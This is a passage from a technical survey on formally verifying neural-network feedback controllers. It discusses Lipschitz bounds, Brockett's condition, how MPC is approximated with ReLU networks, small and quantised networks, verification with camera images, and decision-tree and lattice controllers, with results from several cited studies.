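Every controller that stabilises this plant has a Lipschitz constant above 2, and so a growth bound above 1.4. The constant alone therefore can't prove stability here. It is the same for u = −3x and u = 3x, although the plant settles under the first and diverges under the second. A verifier also needs the direction of the controller's response, which linear relaxation and certificate functions take into account. A small constant can make these methods easier to apply, but they are still needed.

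The lowest workable constant depends on the plant and the task. For a plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu with a above 1 and b positive, the constant must exceed (a − 1)/b, so a faster instability or a weaker motor requires a steeper controller. In *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), the estimated constants of trained robot-arm controllers averaged between 0.2 and 1.3 on a block-pushing task, depending on the network and training method, and between 11 and 15 on a set of kitchen tasks. Smoother kitchen controllers may exist, but a bound that does not reduce performance on block pushing could still exclude every kitchen controller in that study.

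Different parts of one task can also need different slopes. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that one global limit on the slope can't suit every region of the input space and can keep training from reaching the best controller.

### Steering around an obstacle

Some tasks are impossible for any continuous controller, no matter how large its Lipschitz constant. One example is getting a vehicle past an obstacle one metre wide when the vehicle moves forward at a fixed speed and can steer only sideways. If it starts far enough to the left, it can pass only on the left, and likewise for the right. With a continuous controller, the vehicle's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle varies continuously with its sideways starting position. As the start moves from left to right, that position takes every value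 between a pass on the left and a pass on the right, including those the obstacle occupies, so from some starts the vehicle hits the obstacle.

A Lipschitz bound on the controller sets a minimum on how many starting positions fail. If the vehicle takes two seconds to reach the obstacle and the controller has Lipschitz constant L, differences in sideways position can grow by a factor of at most e^(2L) in that time. The failing starts therefore cover a strip at least 1/e^(2L) metres wide, which is 2.5 millimetres if L is 3 and 14 centimetres if L is 1. Lowering the bound makes the controller easier to analyse but increases the minimum width of the strip from which it must crash.

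Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates the general problem with the example of a dog trying to reach a cat on the other side of a rectangular obstacle. By a theorem of John Milnor, if the dog's motion follows a continuous rule and settles at the cat, the region of attraction can't have a hole. The plane outside the obstacle does have a hole, so no continuous controller can bring the dog to the cat from every position there.

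### Brockett's condition

Discontinuity can be necessary even without an obstacle. Suppose a plant moves according to x′ = f(x, u), and a continuous controller u(x) makes it settle at a target. In 1983, Roger Brockett proved that the velocities f(x, u) must include every sufficiently small velocity, in every direction. In one dimension, this holds because the state must move right when it is left of the target and left when it is right of the target. Its velocity therefore changes continuously from positive to negative and takes every small value in between.

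The standard example of a plant that fails this condition is the nonholonomic integrator, which has three state variables and two actions, u and v:

x′ = u,  y′ = v,  z′ = yu − xv.

Moving only in the z direction requires u = v = 0 to keep x and y still, but then z does not change either. The velocity (0, 0, ε) is therefore impossible for every ε except zero, and no continuous controller can make the plant settle at the origin. The plant can still reach every state. For instance, driving x and y clockwise around a square with sides of length 1 returns both to where they began and raises z by 2. Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021) recount in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* that, before Brockett's theorem, researchers often conjectured that being able to steer a plant to every state was enough for a stabilising controller to exist.

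A shopping cart and the competition's unicycle also have this restriction. They can't roll sideways, but they can reach any position by turning and driving. The unicycle's controller is continuous, but the tools' proofs don't contradict the theorem, because the specification only requires the unicycle to reach a small box within ten seconds, not to settle at an exact position and heading.

Kvalheim and Koditschek extend the theorem to safety. They ask when a continuous controller can keep the state inside a bounded region by pushing it inward from every point on the edge. For the nonholonomic integrator, this is possible only if the region's Euler characteristic, a number that describes its shape, is zero. A solid ring has a characteristic of 0, but a solid ball has a characteristic of 1, so no continuous controller can push the state inward everywhere on the ball's surface. This requirement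 is stricter than ordinary safety. A parked cart stays inside its region, but it doesn't move back from the edge if something nudges it there. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives similar conditions for barrier functions, which could save engineers from searching for a certificate that can't exist.

### Ways around the theorems

The theorems assume that the action is a continuous function of the current state alone. A controller that instead switches abruptly, steering left if the vehicle is left of the centre line and right otherwise, works only with perfect sensors. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained such a controller with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and added a small error to the position readings. Near the centre line, the errors kept reversing the steering decision, and the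 vehicle drove straight into the obstacle.

To fix this, they divide the road into two overlapping regions and train one controller to pass on the left and another to pass on the right. The system stores which controller is active and switches only when the vehicle leaves that controller's region. If the overlap is wider than the sensor error, the error can't cause repeated switching. Each controller can be continuous within its own region. This complicates the closed loop, because a verifier has to track which controller is active and prove that every permitted switch is safe.

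A controller can also depend on time. For the nonholonomic integrator, it can drive x and y around loops on a schedule and adjust the size of the loops to move z towards zero. Sontag cites a general result by Jean-Michel Coron for plants that stand still when the action is zero. Time dependence solves Brockett's problem but not the obstacle problem, because under any schedule the vehicle's position after two seconds still varies continuously with its starting position.

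Randomness does help with the obstacle, because the controller can choose a side with a probability of going left that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 across the road. The probability is continuous, although the action is not. The controller must store its choice, since choosing again at every step would send it back and forth in the middle. A proof has to cover both routes from every starting position where both are possible.

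Finally, the designer can exclude the starting positions from which a continuous controller fails. If they form a strip a few millimetres wide, an operator may be able to avoid them. The strip is harder to avoid if the Lipschitz bound is low or the position readings are poor.

### Return against the bound

Barbara and colleagues measured how much a Lipschitz bound reduces performance when a controller must swing up and balance a pendulum with limited torque. The best controller switches abruptly between pushing one way and the other. Even so, a Sandwich network with a bound of 4 achieved a return of −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained network with about as many parameters. With a bound of 3, performance was clearly worse. They tuned the training settings for the unconstrained network, so the comparison probably favours it.

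When Barbara and colleagues delayed the controllers' readings by a tenth of a second, or added small errors chosen to do the most harm, the bounded controller still kept the pendulum upright, while the unconstrained one failed. But a pendulum's angle lies on a circle, so by the same kind of argument as for the obstacle, no controller that varies continuously around the circle can bring the pendulum upright from every start. If the failing starts form a thin set, random tests will rarely include one, so average return can hide this loss.

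*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) found a similar trade-off when a controller imitated an optimal one for a linear plant. When the Lipschitz bound was below 0.51, tightening it worsened performance in normal conditions but improved performance under disturbance. Above 0.51, the bound made no difference because the optimal controller already satisfied it. A designer who knows roughly how steep a good controller has to be can therefore sometimes guarantee a bound without losing performance.

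The second task in Barbara and colleagues' study was the video game Pong, which the controller plays from screen images. The score is the goal difference, from −21 to 21. An unconstrained network averaged 20.1. The table gives the averages for the bounded networks, with four training runs each.

| Lipschitz bound | Spectral normalisation | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | −18.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
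| 10 | −19.4 | −16.9 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 20 | −18.7 | −9.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |

The Sandwich network can win with a bound of 20, so the losses with spectral normalisation at that bound came from the method of enforcing it, not the bound itself. One reason is that spectral normalisation keeps the network's sensitivity far below the bound. With a bound of 20, the greatest sensitivity that Barbara and colleagues could find was about 6, compared with 12 for the Sandwich network. Training also seems to matter. With a bound of 100, both kinds of network had a measured sensitivity of about 42, but those with spectral normalisation scored 14.8 and the Sandwich networks scored 20.2. The networks with spectral normalisation learned far more slowly.

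A bound of 10 lowered the Sandwich network's score by about half a goal per game, but making the network lose then required a deliberate image distortion more than ten times as large. The lower scores at a bound of 5 may be partly due to unfinished training.

The bound guarantees that a small error in the reading changes the network's output only slightly, but none of these results proves anything about the closed loop, such as that the pendulum stays upright or that the paddle reaches the ball. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) also uses the Lipschitz constant to bound how much an error of limited size in the readings can reduce the return of a controller that imitates a teacher. That bound is conservative because the constant describes the steepest response anywhere, including in states the controller may never visit, so a controller with a large constant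 can still be robust in practice.

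## Small networks and low-dimensional inputs

A network with fewer neurons is easier to verify because fewer ReLUs can be undecided, meaning that their inputs could be either positive or negative. The linear bounds on the ReLUs therefore add less error, and the verifier has fewer cases to split. Each calculation is also faster.

But the slopes matter as well as the number of neurons. Suppose the state x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. For a single neuron that contributes 50 max(0, x) to the action, the gap between the upper and lower lines at the origin is 2.5. A hundred neurons that each contribute 0.1 max(0, x + b), with a different constant b for each, have a total gap of at most 0.5. Splitting the range at zero removes the single neuron's relaxation error, but its slope still makes the action vary from 0 to 5 over the positive half, so the next set of states may be wide.

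Depth can also pack a lot of complexity into few neurons. The two-neuron function

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. Ten copies use 20 neurons and have 1,024 linear pieces, each with a slope of 1,024 or −1,024. With one input, a single layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21 pieces.

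Shrinking a trained controller does not reliably make it faster to verify. In tests by Akinwande and colleagues, halving the number of neurons made verification slower on two of the three tasks. The particular weights may explain this, since the tests included only one controller of each size per task.

### How many pieces the best controller has

A network can also be too small to control the plant well. The theory is clearest for model predictive control (MPC) of a linear plant with linear constraints on its states and actions and a quadratic cost. In *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, Karg and Lucia (2018) start from the known result that the best action in this case is a piecewise affine function of the state, meaning that within each region of states it is a linear function plus a constant.

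A small case shows where the pieces come from. Take the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with actions between −1 and 1, and an MPC that looks one step ahead and minimises x(1)² + u(0)². Without the limits, the best action is −x/2. With them, the action is 1 when x is below −2, −x/2 when x is between −2 and 2, and −1 when x is above 2. Two neurons reproduce this exactly:

u = 1 − max(0, x/2 + 1) + max(0, x/2 − 1).

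One neuron is too few, because it can produce only two pieces.

If the MPC plans two steps ahead and adds x(2)² + u(1)² to the cost, the first action becomes −0.6x and reaches its limit at |x| = 5/3. The planned second action reaches its limit at |x| = 3. The complete plan therefore has five regions, but MPC applies only the first action, which still has three pieces, so two neurons are still enough.

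In each region, the plan reaches a different set of limits. The two-step plan has four limits and so 16 possible combinations, but only five occur. Karg and Lucia note that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints, and *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) adds the state dimension. The actual number can be far below the worst case. In *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026), Li and You study a two-state plant with a ten-step horizon, where about 60 limits give around 10¹⁸ possible combinations but only 115 regions.

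Karg and Lucia prove that a ReLU network of known size can represent any such controller exactly, after rescaling its inputs and outputs. Their construction has three steps:

1. Write each action as the difference of two convex piecewise affine functions. In the small case above, these are 1 + max(0, x/2 − 1) and max(0, x/2 + 1).
2. Write each convex function as the maximum of its linear pieces.
3. Compute the maximum one piece at a time, using max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a).

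For a plant with n state variables, each convex function needs a network n + 1 neurons wide, with as many layers as the function has pieces. Karg and Lucia illustrate this with a two-state oscillator whose controller has five regions. The controller splits into two convex functions with three pieces each, so two networks, each with three layers of three neurons, are enough. They trained both networks on 1,000 sampled states until the largest error was below 0.001.

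The size in this theorem is proportional to the number of convex pieces, so it can also grow exponentially with the horizon. A deep network can have far more pieces than neurons, as in the repeated peaks example, but those pieces all depend on the same few weights, so a designer can't place 1,024 pieces freely with 20 neurons.

### Settling for an approximation

A network that only approximates the best controller can be much smaller. Karg and Lucia's larger examples are two masses joined by springs and a cart balancing a pole, each with four state variables and a linear model. They measured how much longer each network took to bring the plant to its target, averaged over 10,000 simulated runs.

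| Plant | Regions in the exact MPC | Network | Extra settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two masses | 2,317 | 6 layers of 6 neurons | 1.5% |
| Two masses | 2,317 | 1 layer of 43 neurons | 12.5% |
| Cart and pole | 1,638 | 6 layers of 10 neurons | 3.8% |
| Cart and pole | 1,638 | 1 layer of 120 neurons | 6.0% |

The deep networks performed better than the single-layer ones, despite having slightly fewer parameters. In simulation, the deep network kept the plant within its limits from fewer sampled starting states than the exact MPC did, 2.3 per cent fewer for the masses and 4.9 per cent fewer for the cart. Karg and Lucia then estimated safe sets of starting states statistically, without a formal proof.

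Li and You completed a proof for a small network. The network controls an object pushed along a line and has three layers of eight neurons, with 177 parameters in total. The proof uses the MPC's cost as a Lyapunov function V. Under the exact MPC, V decreases by at least c|x|² at each step, where |x| is the distance from the target and c is a positive constant. If the network's action differs from the MPC's by at most δ, the error adds at most a|x|δ + bδ² to V, where a and b are constants. Far from the target, the decrease is larger than this increase, so the state must move into a region around the target whose width is proportional to δ.

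The network's action must also stay between −1 and 1. The MPC applies full force in 72 per cent of the certified set, where any error in the network could push the action past the limit. Li and You therefore trained the network to copy a version of the MPC capped at about 0.9991, which gives up less than a thousandth of the available force. They then used an optimisation program to search the whole certified set for the largest difference between the network and the capped MPC, and showed that it was at most 0.0000143.

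Together these results prove that the state converges from every starting point in the set to a region covering 1 per cent of the set's area. In 60 simulated runs, the state reached that region within nine steps and then continued to the target. The set covers only 74 per cent of the states from which the MPC can meet its constraints. The choice of V causes this restriction, so a larger network would not remove it.

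Li and You also derive a network size that is always large enough for such a guarantee. For this plant, one of the permitted sizes has about 10¹⁵ parameters, more than five trillion times as many as the network they certified. The formula covers the worst case, and the required size can grow exponentially with the state dimension. For a chain of masses with 12 state variables, they trained networks with 77,187 parameters. When started near the edge of the test region, one network had a total cost within about 0.01 per cent of the MPC's. But computing all the MPC's regions was impractical for the chain, so they could not check the largest error the same way and relied on simulations instead.

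Network size is not always the obstacle. *Large Scale Model Predictive Control with Neural Networks and Primal Active Sets* (2019) reports ReLU approximations of MPC for problems with thousands of optimisation variables. Both size theorems give a sufficient size, though smaller networks may also work, so in practice designers find the lower limit by training.

### Sixteen neurons for a humanoid

For most reinforcement learning tasks, nobody knows the best controller, so researchers compare small networks with a large one. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, did this for five walking and running robots simulated in MuJoCo. They wanted to run controllers on cheap, low-power chips, so they reduced both the network's width and the precision of its numbers. At 2 bits, for example, a weight or neuron output can take only four values.

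The baseline was a full-precision network with 256 neurons per hidden layer. For each task, Kresse and Lampert chose the lowest precision that kept the average return within one standard deviation of the baseline's, then the narrowest network that still did so, and then the coarsest inputs. The table gives the median returns of ten trained networks of each kind, from their later paper on controllers made of lookup tables, *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2026).

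| Task | Neurons per layer | Bits | Baseline return | Small network's return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 6,200 | 6,000 | −3% |
| Walker2d | 128 | 2 | 5,000 | 4,700 | −6% |
| HalfCheetah | 256 | 3 | 11,500 | 10,500 | −9% |
| Ant | 64 | 2 | 5,600 | 4,700 | −16% |
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | 2,800 | 1,900 | −32% |

One standard deviation is a generous margin when training runs vary this much. The small Hopper networks fell within it even though their median return is about a third below the baseline's. The middle half of these networks scored between 1,100 and 3,300, against 2,100 to 3,300 for the baseline, so they could do just as well but scored poorly more often. The HalfCheetah network kept its full width, so its loss must come from the lower precision or from chance. For the other tasks, these figures do not separate the effects of width and precision.

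The humanoid result is the most surprising, because a 16-neuron network lost almost no performance on what looks like the hardest task. A tool might still be unable to verify this controller, because the humanoid simulator gives it 376 numbers at each step, while the largest plant with a completed proof in the 2026 tool competition had 12 state variables. The humanoid's feet also repeatedly hit and leave the ground, so a proof would have to cover every possible sequence of contacts.

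Kresse and Lampert did not attempt closed-loop verification, and low precision could make it harder because rounding makes a network's output jump between levels. A verification tool can treat the rounding as an error of up to half a step, but with only four levels, half a step is a sixth of the neuron's range. The tool could instead check every combination of values, but a single layer of 16 such neurons has about 4.3 billion.

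### Pruning and distillation

Designers can also start with a large network and shrink it by pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. Kresse and Lampert cite several reinforcement learning studies as evidence that standard networks are much larger than their tasks require. Networks in these studies lost more than 95 per cent of their weights with no drop in return. The comparison is of return, not of how easily a tool can complete a proof.

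Pruning 95 per cent of the weights in a layer of 256 neurons may still leave the verifier with 256 ReLUs to bound, but it can narrow the range of each neuron's input. Suppose a neuron adds 256 inputs, each between −1 and 1 with a weight of 0.1, to a constant of 2. The sum could lie between −23.6 and 27.6, so the ReLU could be active or inactive. With only 13 of those weights left, the sum lies between 0.7 and 3.3, so the ReLU is always active and the neuron is linear. Retraining after pruning may enlarge the remaining weights and undo some of this narrowing.

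Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy a large one, the teacher. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) uses a version designed for verification, which tries to reduce both the student's copying error and its Lipschitz constant. At each training step, it computes two directions, one that would reduce the error fastest and one that would reduce the Lipschitz constant fastest. When the two broadly agree, it moves in the direction halfway between them. When they conflict, it reduces the copying error but removes the part of the move that would raise the Lipschitz constant.

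For example, suppose the copying error falls fastest along (1, 0) and the student's Lipschitz constant falls fastest along (−1, 1). Moving along (1, 0) would increase the Lipschitz constant. The method instead moves along (0.5, 0.5), which still reduces the error and, for a small enough step, barely changes the Lipschitz constant.

The designer can then let the student control the plant, but any copying error may reduce the return. Alternatively, the teacher can keep control while the student, which is simpler, is used only in the proof, as the smaller cruise controller is in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*. This does not reduce the return, but the proof must allow for the largest difference between teacher and student, so it may cover fewer starting states.

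### Camera images

A camera creates two problems for a verifier. First, it adds many inputs. A colour image of 200 by 360 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, compared with the handful of inputs in the tool competition. Second, nobody can write down every image the camera might produce in a given state, because the image also depends on things like the weather, the light and the paint of other cars. Researchers have written exact geometric models of what a camera sees in simple scenes, but Geng and colleagues point out that building these models takes a lot of work and has to be redone for each system.

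The most direct solution is to use other sensors that report position and speed, which keeps the controller's input small but rules out tasks that depend on vision. A designer can also use one network to reduce the image to a few estimates and a simple controller to act on them. The closed-loop proof can then assume a limit on the estimates' errors, as Lin and colleagues did for their rover. The hard part is then showing that the vision network stays within that limit.

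### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another approach is to train a network to generate images from the plant's state, then feed its output to the controller. The combined network takes a few state variables as input and outputs an action, so ordinary verification tools can analyse it. Extra inputs, called latent variables, represent everything else that affects the image, and the proof covers all their values within a chosen range.

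Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied this to an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and the generator has two latent variables. They divided the states into 128 × 128 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each cell, repeating this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. An earlier method that bounded the steering separately from the aircraft's motion ended with 661 cells near the centre line. Bounding them together left 383, and bounding two consecutive control steps together left 240. The result proves that the aircraft approaches the centre line and stays near it when the generator replaces the camera.

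Earlier work had already simplified the task by shrinking the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes. The controller receives 128 numbers instead of 216,000. That is enough to follow a line, but each remaining pixel covers about 560 original ones, so a small object on the taxiway could disappear from the image. This loss does not affect the proof, because the specification doesn't cover obstacles.

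In Cai and colleagues' second, harder task, a convolutional network, a common design for image processing, must brake a car before it hits a stopped vehicle. They divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells. With the controller running at 20 steps per second, simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells. The tool could not prove any of the other cells safe when it analysed one step at a time. When it chained three steps, it proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 unknown.

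The cells explain much of this. Each covers a speed range of 0.3 m/s, and a control step lasts 0.05 seconds, so unless the car brakes harder than 6 m/s², some states in a cell remain in the same speed range after one step. The tool then enlarges the set to whole cells again, so the set must include a car that never slows down and creeps into the obstacle. Over three steps, braking at 2 m/s² is enough to leave the speed range.

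Cai and colleagues therefore tried making the controller act less often. At ten steps per second, the share of unknown cells fell from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent, and at five it fell to 3.5 per cent. The number of cells with a simulated crash rose by only 1.7 and 4.4 per cent respectively. Reducing the control rate thus sacrificed some performance but allowed more proofs to be completed, at least for the generated images. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead let the controller act continuously. In each cell they replace the combined network with a linear formula plus an error band, which an ordinary reachability tool can analyse without counting control steps.

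All these proofs assume that the generator can produce every relevant image, but training it to imitate typical images does not ensure this. Fog, a wet surface or unfamiliar markings could result in an image that no permitted setting of the latent variables reproduces. In the braking task, each latent variable could vary only between −0.01 and 0.01, so the proof may cover little variation in the images at each distance. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

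### Several simple controllers for one complicated one

Geng and colleagues use distillation to avoid modelling the camera. They train small student networks, which read the state directly, to copy a controller that reads images, and then verify the students. The image controller still controls the plant. Because one student rarely copies the image controller well everywhere, they divide the starting states into regions and train several students. If a student's reachable set is too loose, they retrain it with a lower Lipschitz target. If a student copies the image controller poorly, they divide its region further.

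They then estimate how far apart the teacher and student can drift. In each region, they run both controllers from 60 random starts and record the largest distance between the two trajectories for each start. They take the 58th smallest of these 60 distances as a bound that covers a new random start with 95 per cent probability. They then enlarge the student's reachable set by this amount and check whether it still ends inside the goal.

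The table shows the share of safe starting cells that each method certified. A cell counted as safe if ten simulated runs from it all succeeded. The method in the first results column applies the same kind of statistics to the image controller without using a student.

| Task | Statistics alone | One student | Several students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 66% | 47% | 79% |
| Mountain car | 47% | 72% | 72% |
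| Cart and pole | 67% | 72% | 75% |

With several students, the method failed to certify between a fifth and a third of the safe cells. It also isn't sound. On the mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, simulations found failures in about 2 per cent of certified cells. Geng and colleagues state their 95 per cent guarantee for the whole reachable set, but the statistical bound supports a weaker claim about one randomly drawn start, so a small group of starts in a certified region could still fail.

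This method uses images from the system's own camera, so it does not depend on how realistic a generator is. It assumes that each state always produces the same image, and that engineers can record matching states and images in a test facility. When Geng and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pendulum's state before producing each image, and re-estimated the bounds to include them, the certified share fell from 79 to 53 per cent. If the camera's conditions change after certification, the old bounds no longer apply, and engineers have to collect new runs.

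## Controllers built from explicit pieces

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, but its pieces must be worked out from the weights, and there can be too many to enumerate. A designer can avoid this by building the controller from an explicit list of regions, each with one action or one simple formula. If a set of states lies within one region, the verifier can look up the exact action or formula. If the set crosses a boundary, the verifier splits it there and handles each part in turn. The controller then adds no relaxation error, and the remaining errors come from the plant and from the shapes used to represent the sets.

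Three kinds of controller work this way: decision trees, two-level lattice networks, and controllers that hold one action for each cell of a grid.

### Extracting a decision tree from a network

A decision tree is a branching sequence of yes-or-no tests on the state. Each test usually compares one number with a threshold, for example by checking whether a pole leans more than 0.02 radians to the right. Every path ends at a leaf, which holds an action. A tree with 16 leaves therefore divides the states into 16 boxes with one action each.

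Trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, which usually adjusts a controller by following gradients. A small change to a threshold leaves the action in most states exactly as it was, so there is no useful gradient to follow. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoided this problem by training a network first and then fitting a tree to it. Their method, VIPER, repeats four steps:

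1. Run the current controller and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network itself.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
3. Resample the states so that those where a mistake would be expensive appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data so far.

The third step weights each state by how much more future reward the network estimates for its own action than for the worst possible action. If the worst action loses 1 point in one state and 100 points in another, the second state appears 100 times as often in the training data. The tree can then use its limited number of tests on the states where a wrong action loses the most reward.

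Bastani and colleagues tried this on the video game Pong, giving the tree seven numbers that describe the game instead of screen images. They compared VIPER with DAgger, an older method that treats all mistakes as equally bad. The table gives the number of nodes (tests and leaves) in the smallest tree that reached each score. The best possible score is 21.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
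| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The tree that matched the network's perfect score of 21 had 769 nodes, six times as many as the tree that scored 20.

There are no equations for the Atari version of Pong, so nobody could prove that the tree always wins. Bastani and colleagues wrote their own simplified game, in which a paddle must keep a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games. But when they wrote the game and the tree as linear inequalities and gave them to Z3, a logic solver, it found that the paddle could move back and forth and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen.

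The original network did not make this mistake, although it may have had others that no one could find. The tree was also easy to fix. Bastani and colleagues used the counterexample to identify the wrong action, then added one test at the top of the tree to replace it. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always bounces back up within 40 steps. The same argument applies again after each bounce, so the paddle never misses in a game of any length.

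### How little a tree can need, and how much

A decision tree with one test and two actions earned the maximum return of 200 on a task where a cart balances a pole while moving to the right. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up. The proof covers only the first ten control steps and uses a linear approximation of the plant.

A perfect return did not mean the cart was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, and neither the tree nor the network brought the cart and pole to rest. Bastani and colleagues therefore extracted another tree from a teacher designed for stability, this time with a linear formula at each leaf. Sum-of-squares programming took 3.9 seconds to find a Lyapunov function for the formula that applies at the target state. They took the part of the function's sublevel set inside that formula's leaf as the region of attraction. The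 proof is incomplete because a trajectory could stay in the sublevel set and still cross into the other leaf, where a different formula applies. A complete proof needs a sublevel set that fits entirely within one leaf.

Linear leaves can save many nodes. Suppose the best action is u = −3x for x between −1 and 1, and the tree's action must be within 0.1 of it. A leaf with a constant action can cover an action range of 0.2, so the tree needs 30 leaves. If the best action is −3(x + y), with y also between −1 and 1, the tree needs 3,600 leaves, and with four such state variables it needs about 207 million. A tree with linear leaves needs only one leaf in each case.

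Real tasks do not always require such accuracy everywhere. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree of 9,757 nodes had a return of 4,014, which is 4 per cent below the 4,189 of the network it copied. However, that network was far weaker than Kresse and Lampert's baseline, which had a median return of 11,500. Copying a faster runner might take a larger tree or lose more of the return.

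### Searching for smaller trees

VIPER does not search for the smallest tree that performs well enough. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. One reason is that the best small tree may follow a different strategy from the network's.

Later methods search for a good tree directly. Most work on finite models, in which the plant is always in one of a fixed list of states and the probability of every next state is known. *SPOT* (2025) describes OMDT, which writes the whole problem as one optimisation program and finds the tree with the highest return within a size limit. This shows exactly how much capability is lost on the model by limiting the tree's size, but the program quickly becomes too large to solve. *SPOT* breaks it into smaller problems and solves them repeatedly.

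*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) compares two ways of using a model. The tool dtControl starts with an optimal controller and builds a tree that reproduces it exactly. It can handle large models but can't save nodes by choosing a slightly worse controller. The newer tool dtPAYNT searches over controllers as well as trees. Given up to 20 minutes for each model and tree depth, it found trees with a good balance between size and return on most of the benchmark models. On two models, one of them tic-tac-toe, its trees matched the optimal return but needed more tests than dtControl's. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) also trades some optimality for trees that are easier to explain.

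A tree small enough to verify may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the tests that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. The simple repair in the Pong example was possible partly because the tree had only 15 tests.

These direct methods show how much performance a tree loses on a finite model. For a continuous plant, such as a car, the designer must first divide the states into a finite number of groups, and the proof must account for any difference between the resulting model and the plant.

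### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network is a ReLU network whose layers compute a fixed pattern of minimums and maximums. It starts from N linear functions of the state, ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, and arranges them in M groups. The action is

u(x) = max over the groups of (min over the functions in the group).

The MPC from the earlier example applies −x/2, limited to between −1 and 1. It can be written as u = max(−1, min(1, −x/2)), which uses three linear functions in two groups.

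With this formula, the action can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal, so N functions have at most N(N − 1)/2 boundaries. For two state variables and 32 functions, the limit is 496 lines, which divide the plane into at most 123,257 regions, few enough for a verifier to check them all.

*Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) uses this to prove that a verifier can compute the exact reachable set of a linear plant after one control step in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most as a fixed power of the network's size. The result holds for a fixed number of state variables, and the power grows with that number, so it does not contradict the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks. With six state variables, 32 functions can divide the state space into about 20 trillion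 regions.

Their practical tool, L-TLLBox, computes the range of actions over a box of states instead of listing every region. If the range is narrow enough, it accepts the box. Otherwise, it cuts every side in half and repeats the check on the smaller boxes. After each step, it stores a box around the reachable set. This box is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest possible one, but it loses the relations between state variables.

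L-TLLBox and the general tool NNV, which doesn't use the lattice structure, were tested on the same 40 lattice networks, each controlling a randomly generated linear plant with two state variables for three steps. L-TLLBox completed all 40 problems, while NNV completed only 11 within the limit of four days per problem. On those 11, L-TLLBox was between 32 and 5,392 times faster. In the most extreme case, it took 25 seconds and NNV took nearly 39 hours. L-TLLBox's final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so it was sometimes less precise.

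The comparison does not measure how much performance a designer may lose by choosing a lattice. The 40 networks came from a verification benchmark and the plants were random, so there was no return to measure. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that lattice networks can represent every function that ordinary ReLU networks can, but they may need many more neurons because every distinct linear piece needs its own linear function. The earlier 20-neuron network with 1,024 pieces would need 1,024 linear functions. A fair test would train a lattice and an ordinary network for the same task, then compare their returns and verification times.

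### One action per cell

The third kind of controller divides the state space into a grid and takes a single action throughout each cell. The action can still come from a large neural network. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) adds a fixed layer in front of an ordinary network that replaces the value of each state variable with the limits of the interval it falls in. If the intervals are 0.1 wide, speeds of 30.02 and 30.07 both become the pair (30.0, 30.1), so the network outputs the same action for both if the other inputs also match. Standard reinforcement learning then trains the remaining layers.

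The BBReach verifier splits the current set of states along the cell boundaries, runs the network once for each cell, and applies the plant equations to each part using that cell's action. It doesn't use the network's weights, so the number of layers and the activation function do not matter. BBReach also merges neighbouring boxes where it can, because otherwise their number could grow at every step.

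Using one action per cell eliminates the error in bounding a network's action, which can grow very quickly. When Tian and colleagues used Polar, a tool based on Taylor models, to bound an ordinary network in an example with two state variables, this error grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. They report that their controllers earned returns comparable to those of ordinary networks, and that BBReach was faster and more precise than tools that bound the network.

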